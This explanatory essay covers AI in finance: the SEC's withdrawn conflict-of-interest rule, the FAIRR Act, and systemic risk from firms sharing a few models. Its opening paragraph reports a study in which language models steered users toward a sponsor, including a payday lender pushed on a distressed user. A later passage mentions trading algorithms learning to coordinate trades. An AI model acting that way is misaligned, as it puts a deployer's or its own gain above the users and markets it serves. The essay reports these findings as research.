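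Language models can show a similar bias when the company that deploys them has something to sell. *Just Ask for a Table*, a 2026 study, tested ten open-source models and two from OpenAI with instructions that gently favored a sponsor. The open-source models recommended the sponsored option in between 17% and 81% of trials. In a separate test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, brought up the sponsor's flight in 79 of 100 trials even though the user had asked to book with another airline. In another test, newer GPT models still promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress.

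Brokers and advisers already have a duty not to put their own interests first when they recommend investments. Gensler was concerned about the other ways an app influences customers, such as flashing buttons, colors and push notifications. He argued in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that these may not count as advice or recommendations, so the existing protections may not apply.

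On 26 July 2023, the SEC voted 3-2 along party lines to propose a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology that firms use to interact with investors, according to NAPA, a trade association for retirement plan advisers. Firms would have had to examine that technology for any conflict that put their own interests first, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effects, and keep records of what they did. Telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough.

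The two Republican commissioners objected strongly. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, called the proposal hostile to technology and said it abandoned the idea that informed investors can think for themselves. She expected small firms to give up useful tools because they couldn't afford to comply. The SEC had estimated 25 hours of initial work for a firm with simple technology and 350 for one with complex technology, and Peirce found these figures hard to reconcile with the process the SEC described. She also asked how a firm could test enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands.

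Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, called the rule "breathtakingly broad" and said it was unnecessary because the SEC had strengthened its rules on conflicts in 2019. Industry groups made similar complaints. The Insured Retirement Institute, for example, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens," according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

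The dissenters were right that the proposal was broad. It covered any function or model that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investors' behavior, and the SEC acknowledged that this could include a spreadsheet. The SEC replied that firms with simple tools could take simpler steps to check them.

The SEC had a better reply on disclosure. In passages Peirce quoted, it said that a single notice at the start of the relationship might be too long or too vague, because conflicts could change over time and differ between investors. In Gensler's example of an app that learns he dislikes green, the firm could hardly list in advance which colors it would show each customer.

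Uyeda's claim that the rule was unnecessary is also less convincing than his complaint about its scope. He said that if the SEC was worried about interactions that were not recommendations, it should have written a narrower rule for those. That might have been the best solution, but the SEC never adopted a narrower rule. It withdrew the proposal as of 17 June 2025, along with 13 others, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). The SEC would have to issue a new proposal to revive the idea, which seems unlikely soon because Uyeda is now one of two commissioners.

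### The harm nobody could foresee

Gensler asked how to hold people liable for "truly unpredictable harm" but did not answer. He said some of it would "play out in the courts" and that, for now, most deception and manipulation by AI would probably be programmable or predictable.

Predictable harm can go unpunished. Rauterberg points out that the law against market manipulation requires intent, which may be hard to prove when an algorithm worked out the strategy by itself. If a careless firm's model learned to move a benchmark price, the firm might escape a manipulation charge even though a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger. Gensler's question about whether the firm acted reasonably helps only where negligence is enough for liability.

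Although Gensler used their categories, Feldman and Stein wrote that existing law leaves little room to manage what AI does in finance. They also wrote that AI's activity is too diffuse to govern just by pursuing the people and companies that securities law now targets. They proposed "touchpoint regulation," a new structure built around touchpoints, types of evil and types of players.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, had already introduced a more direct proposal in December 2023, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act. The bill would make anyone who deployed an AI model liable for what the model did, as if they had done it themselves with the required state of mind. This would not apply if they "took reasonable steps to prevent" the conduct and its outcome, for example by enforcing written compliance policies.

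Gensler mentioned the bill in a footnote and described it as "essentially imposing strict liability" with that exception. Rauterberg considers it close to a negligence standard, but the two descriptions lead to much the same result in practice. In the front-running example, the bill would change nothing for the owner who ordered the scheme. It would make the predictable version much easier to prosecute, because the SEC would no longer need to show that anyone was reckless. But the firm that hid client orders and tested its model might still avoid liability by pointing to those precautions. The bill would therefore address carelessness more than unpredictable harm, and clients of a careful firm could still lose money without anyone being liable.

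The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argued that the bill went too far because it would blame AI providers for what their users did. The wording allows that reading, since the bill covers anyone who "directly or indirectly" deploys a model or causes someone else to, and does not define those terms. It also bars developers from using a waiver to escape civil liability for design defects that lead to securities violations, which would give some protection to an adviser who rents a faulty model.

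In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, a New York University student note, Choudhuri objected that the bill could discourage innovation by punishing people who could not have foreseen what their models would do. This objection seems to underrate the bill's exception for reasonable steps. Choudhuri would instead vary the liability standard according to how the model is used. Strict liability would apply if a company let an autonomous system prepare the documents for a share offering without meaningful safeguards. The SEC would have to prove scienter if a model helped draft routine disclosures under close human supervision.

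Another proposal would do more for the clients in the unpredictable version. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that when a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or intentional wrong, courts should let the victim take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence of what the defendant did wrong. The clients could then use the front-running itself as their evidence. A firm could face a trial despite having taken every precaution it could think of, which is a heavy burden, but without such a rule the clients bear the loss.

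The SEC has not settled this question. Choudhuri writes that the SEC's work on AI has centered on disclosure and has not substantively addressed models that act autonomously. The enforcement cases from Delphia to GenesisAI fit that description because they concerned what people told investors or clients.

The first FAIRR bill got a committee hearing in January 2024, and LegiScan's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023) lists no later action. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on 6 August 2026. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules requiring firms to test and monitor their AI, limit its use and keep it under human oversight. These requirements are close to the guardrails Gensler described at Yale. The summary lists issuers, brokers and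 dealers among those covered but doesn't mention investment advisers, so the firm in the front-running example might not have to follow the rules.

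## Why might reliance on a few AI models cause a financial crisis?

A firm that has sound guardrails and treats its clients fairly can still add to the risk of a financial crisis. It cannot detect this risk by looking only at its own operations, because the risk depends on how many other firms use the same model.

Gensler expected economies of scale and network effects to leave the market with "a handful of base models". A leading base model costs a lot to train but little to offer to one more customer, which gives large suppliers an advantage. A popular service also collects more data from its users, which helps it improve and attract more of them. In a footnote to the SEC's published text, Gensler pointed out that the three largest cloud providers already had ties to leading generative AI: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with its own Gemini.

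Thousands of financial firms would then build applications on these few models. Gensler's speech mentioned 8,316 institutions, but he took that number from the film *Her*, not from a count of firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, suggested in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that regulators could count how many firms use each popular model.

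Firms that share a model could get into trouble together in two ways:

- **Herding on a common signal.** The software works, but it gives everyone the same bad advice. Suppose 100 bond funds ask one model about a property company's debt, and the model overstates the risk. They all try to sell on the same morning. A fund that sells by mistake can usually find buyers who disagree with it, but here the likely buyers have consulted the same model. The price collapses, and funds that borrowed against the bonds must sell other assets to repay their loans.
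- **Dependence on a common supplier.** Suppose 100 banks use one model to screen payments for fraud, and the supplier's servers fail at 10 a.m. The banks have not made the same judgment about anything, but they must all either stop payments or let them through unchecked.

Server failures and shared bad advice have different remedies. A bank that runs its own copy of the model can keep working when the supplier's servers fail, but a fund with its own copy would still get the same bad advice about the bonds as everyone else.

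Neither event has to become a crisis. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that AI could amplify weaknesses finance already has, such as heavy borrowing, common exposures and services with no substitute. If the bond funds in the example had no debts, their investors would lose money, but the funds would not have to sell anything else.

### The 2020 paper behind the speech

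Gensler developed the argument while he was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2020, he and Lily Bailey, then his research assistant, wrote *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, which examined the effects of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

In *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, Vereckey summarizes five ways that AI could make finance more fragile, according to the paper. Firms might train their models on the same data, which would produce "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep". They might also choose similar model designs. Activity might move to less regulated companies, models at different firms might learn to coordinate, and standardized chatbots might steer many clients into the same investments.

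Gensler and Bailey cited the 2008 crisis as a precedent. Before the crisis, the financial industry relied too heavily on three credit rating agencies to judge collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The 2008 example is better evidence than the search engines and cloud providers Gensler mentioned at Yale, because it involved financial firms sharing a mistaken judgment. It also shows that finance can develop a monoculture without AI.

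In a passage quoted in Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, the paper hypothesized that deep learning "may lead to" more systemic risk. It concluded more confidently that deep learning was "likely to increase systemic risks", as quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023). Gensler later told Bloomberg that AI could cause "the crisis of 2032 or 2028", according to Vereckey, so the absence of such a crisis by late 2026 does not refute him.

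### A worked example

Suppose that 100 firms each have a 5% chance of a serious model error in a given year. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average number of firms in error | Chance that 20 or more err together | Chance that all 100 err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm has its own independent model | 5 | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| Two independent models, 50 firms on each | 5 | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 400 |
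| One shared model | 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

If all the firms share one model, they all err together in one year out of 20 on average, and none of them err in the other 19. Adding a second supplier makes it much less likely that every firm errs in the same year, but it roughly doubles the chance that at least half of them do, because either model can fail.

The numbers are invented, and real firms would not all use a model for the same task or suffer equally from its errors. The example still shows why inspecting firms one at a time can miss the danger. Any firm a regulator inspected would have a 5% risk of error, whichever arrangement it belonged to.

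### Why rules for single firms would not be enough

Model risk guidance covers how a bank should test and monitor its models. Each of the 100 firms could follow such guidance, measure the 5% risk correctly and reasonably decide to accept it. But its own tests would not show that the other 99 had accepted the same risk from the same model. Gensler therefore said that the existing guidance needed an update but even an updated version "won't be sufficient". He called for new thinking about macroprudential policy but did not propose a specific measure.

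The 2020 paper was more concrete. According to a summary by Universität Hamburg (2021), Gensler and Bailey suggested stress tests, reviews comparing many firms at once, and financial buffers for the network as well as for each firm. They also wanted regulators to accept several ways of complying with a rule, because a single standard could push firms toward the same kind of model.

Axios discussed two simpler ideas. Regulators could make firms that use AI hold more capital, which would help 100 firms survive making the same mistake but would not prevent it. They could also require firms to check AI results against a simpler, more explainable model, which could catch a strange result if the simpler model did not share the flaw.

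On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced the main guidance document, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with limited human oversight) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, but not the large language models that many firms now share, which were central to Gensler's warning.

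The new guidance also has little force. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It recommends that a bank consider whether several of its models rely on the same data or assumptions, but it does not extend that check to models at other banks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to generative AI. The agencies also plan to ask the public for information about generative AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned on 9 July.

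Other authorities have mostly concentrated on monitoring. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025, it received 28 responses, and few respondents collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. In Britain, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

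### How few suppliers does finance depend on?

Finance already relies heavily on a few model suppliers, though not on just one. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed financial firms around the world for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. These figures total well over 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier. About 63% had built internal workflows on outside models.

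British surveys suggest that concentration has grown. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked financial firms to name their main suppliers. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of mentions in 2024, up from 18% in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board.

The two regulators repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, that only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about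 safety. About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported.

These figures support Gensler's worry about suppliers more than his worry about herding. Garvey and colleagues found that four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office. A bank that uses a model to write software could suffer from an outage or a faulty update, but it would not be using the model to decide which bonds to sell.

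Firms also keep AI away from final trading decisions. In the 2026 British survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades in the coming year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Human approval gives some protection against herding, but not much if the people at 100 firms all read the same model's analysis before deciding.

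In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found little empirical evidence that AI was affecting markets by making firms act alike. But it also said that no direct measures of this were available, so regulators could easily have missed such an effect. It cited a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors already relied on one service for its outages to affect trading, although such effects are much less serious than a financial crisis.

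A year later the Bank of England was more worried. Its Financial Policy Committee said in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that advances in AI were deepening connections across finance "through common technologies and providers". It also warned about the complex and circular financing of AI companies. This is a different danger from the one Gensler described, because if those companies' investments failed, their lenders could suffer even if they had never used an AI model.

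### Do AI traders herd more than people?

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Later that year, two Federal Reserve economists published experiments that suggested otherwise.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. Each trader received a private signal about whether an asset's value was high or low, and could see earlier trades. Herding meant ignoring the signal to follow the other traders.

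The models based their decisions on their own signals 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded their signals because of other people's trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When they did so, they tended to trade against the crowd.

This is good evidence against the idea that language models simply copy human panic. But it does not test Gensler's scenario, because every trader had a separate signal. If 60 traders have good news, 40 have bad news, and they all follow their own signals, some buy and others sell. If all 100 get their signal from one model and follow it, they all trade in the same direction. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that monoculture was not the focus of their work.

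In a variation of the experiment that is closer to Gensler's concern, red stood for good news and green for bad, and the models gave very few rational responses. They had apparently learned the colors' usual meanings from human writing, so firms that used these models could all have misread the same signal.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) challenges Gensler more directly. It describes markets of a type that often produces bubbles when people trade in them. Language models usually kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, including when every trader used the same model. A monoculture can therefore be stable if the shared model is right. However, as Hansen and Lee point out, these traders could calculate the value because they knew the expected dividends and interest rates. Investors who bought complex debt before 2008 did not have such certain information.

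The type of AI also matters. In simulations described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), agents that learned by trial and error had a strong bias toward exiting early, while language models did not. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trial-and-error trading algorithms also learned to coordinate their trades and earned more than they could have under competition. Results for language models therefore do not show that AI trading in general is safe.

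### Would competing models make different mistakes?

Competition between AI models does less to prevent a crisis if the models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would therefore weaken the most obvious objection to Gensler, that competition will keep firms from depending on one model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The result barely changed after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

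In the example of two models with 50 firms on each, all 100 firms err together one time in 400 if the models fail independently. If the models' failures had a correlation of 0.77, this would happen about one time in 26, which is not much better than one time in 20 with a single model. This is only an illustration, because forecasting errors are not the same as serious failures at a bank.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Models chose the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which could explain part of the agreement between accurate models. Still, firms using better models might have fewer bad years but make mistakes that are no more varied.

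Firms can also tune a model with their own data, which should create some variety, especially if a firm has information that its competitors lack. But the finding about base architecture suggests that tuned versions of one model may keep many of its errors. Tuning could even make firms more alike if they all tune for the same goal. Hansen and Lee gave their models extra guidance on maximizing profit, as a rough substitute for the tuning a financial firm might do. The models then followed other traders more often when this was profitable, though they still tended not to herd.

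Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer another way to avoid dependence on a few suppliers. In July 2025 they held six of the top 25 places on a public ranking of language models, according to the Financial Stability Board, and by November 2026 the Bank of England had noted further gains in their capabilities. A bank can run such a model on its own computers, so an outage at the developer need not affect it. But banks that use the same open-weight model can still all make the same mistake.
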